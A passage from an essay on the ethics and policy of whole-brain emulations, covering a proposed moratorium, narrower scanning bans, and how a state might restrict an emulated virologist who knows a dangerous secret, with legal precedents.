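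Sandberg raises several practical problems, such as whether a contract or marriage still binds both copies after one person becomes two. As a weaker alternative to rights, Bradley and Saad suggest taxing any use of an AI that would count as mistreatment if the AI mattered morally, with a higher rate for systems that show more signs of mattering. Such a tax might restrain a company with thin profits, but a military laboratory would pay it and continue.

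### A ban

The surest way to avoid both leaking dangerous information and wronging an emulated person by confining them is not to make the emulation. Bradley and Saad suggest a worldwide moratorium on emulations and AI systems more advanced than today's, until people know how to make them safe and treat them well. They admit that the chance to impose one is fleeting and that the idea may be unrealistic. Bans on particular kinds of system would be easier to agree on.

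As long as one emulation needs tens of thousands of chips, inspectors would have few places to look. That advantage would shrink as computers improved. A ban on running emulations would also have to cover detailed scans of whole human brains, because otherwise people could stockpile scans and run them later.

A ban on emulation would harm no emulated person, because none would exist. People who hoped to survive as emulations would lose that chance, and others would lose the help that emulated scientists might have given them. Doubt about whether emulations would be conscious makes the first loss smaller. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls the chance that uploads would not be conscious a reason not to upload at all.

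A narrower ban might forbid scanning only those who had worked on weapons or dangerous viruses. This would remove most of the special danger with little burden on everyone else. But if emulation became a real way to survive death, biologists would have to give up that chance to study pandemics, and some of the best would choose another field.

### The scientist who knows too much

Suppose a virologist discovered in an experiment a simple way to make a virus spread more easily. She told nobody and moved on to vaccines. Years later she became a donor, and her emulation now works on vaccines too. The emulated virologist has done nothing wrong and does not want to tell anyone about the discovery.

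States already deal with living people who, like the emulated person, know dangerous secrets. Officials who handle secrets promise to keep them for life and face prosecution if they don't. Many must submit their writing for review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without review, even though the government did not claim in that case that the book revealed any secrets. The state restricts what these people say, but they can generally live at home, see their families and leave their jobs.

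Governments have sometimes gone further. In 1945 Britain held ten German nuclear scientists for six months at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. Mordechai Vanunu, who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a newspaper, served 18 years in prison, and since his release in 2004 Israel has restricted his travel and his contact with foreigners. Neither case is a good precedent for the virologist, because the Germans had worked for an enemy state and went home after six months, and Vanunu had already disclosed what he knew.

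Thieves could copy an emulated person, restart her and question her without her ever remembering it, which they could not do to a living colleague. This is a weakness of her file and the computers that run it, so the restrictions should apply there first. She could have one running copy on tamper-resistant hardware and one encrypted backup, with the key divided among several people who must all agree to use it. A reviewer could read what she intends to publish, as reviewers do for intelligence officers. Otherwise she could see whom she liked, choose her work and stop when she wanted. She would lose the freedom to copy herself and to move to a host of her choice, which is a real loss but far from imprisonment. She might still reveal dangerous information, as any living colleague who knew it might.

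If the hardware is too slow or too easy to break, the choice becomes harder. The best argument for confining her is the precedent of quarantine, since societies sometimes confine innocent people who carry an infection, and most of us accept it. But quarantine usually ends within weeks, while her knowledge could stay dangerous for decades. The longer the state confines her, the more it owes her, including company, a say in how fast she runs, and regular review by someone outside the laboratory. After an honest account of the risks, she should also be free to choose a long pause or an attempt to remove the memory, and the state should give weight to her refusal if she wants neither.

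Deleting her would be much worse, and the project would have little excuse for it. Its staff knew she was a virologist when they scanned her, and they could have asked her beforehand whether she knew anything too dangerous to copy.

A government that recovers a stolen copy of her has no such responsibility for the danger. Even so, deleting the copy would be like police rescuing a kidnapped scientist and then killing her in case the kidnappers came back. The government would have good reason to pause the copy and encrypt it while it worked out who else had the file. It would then have to wake her and explain that an earlier version of her exists and already has her job.
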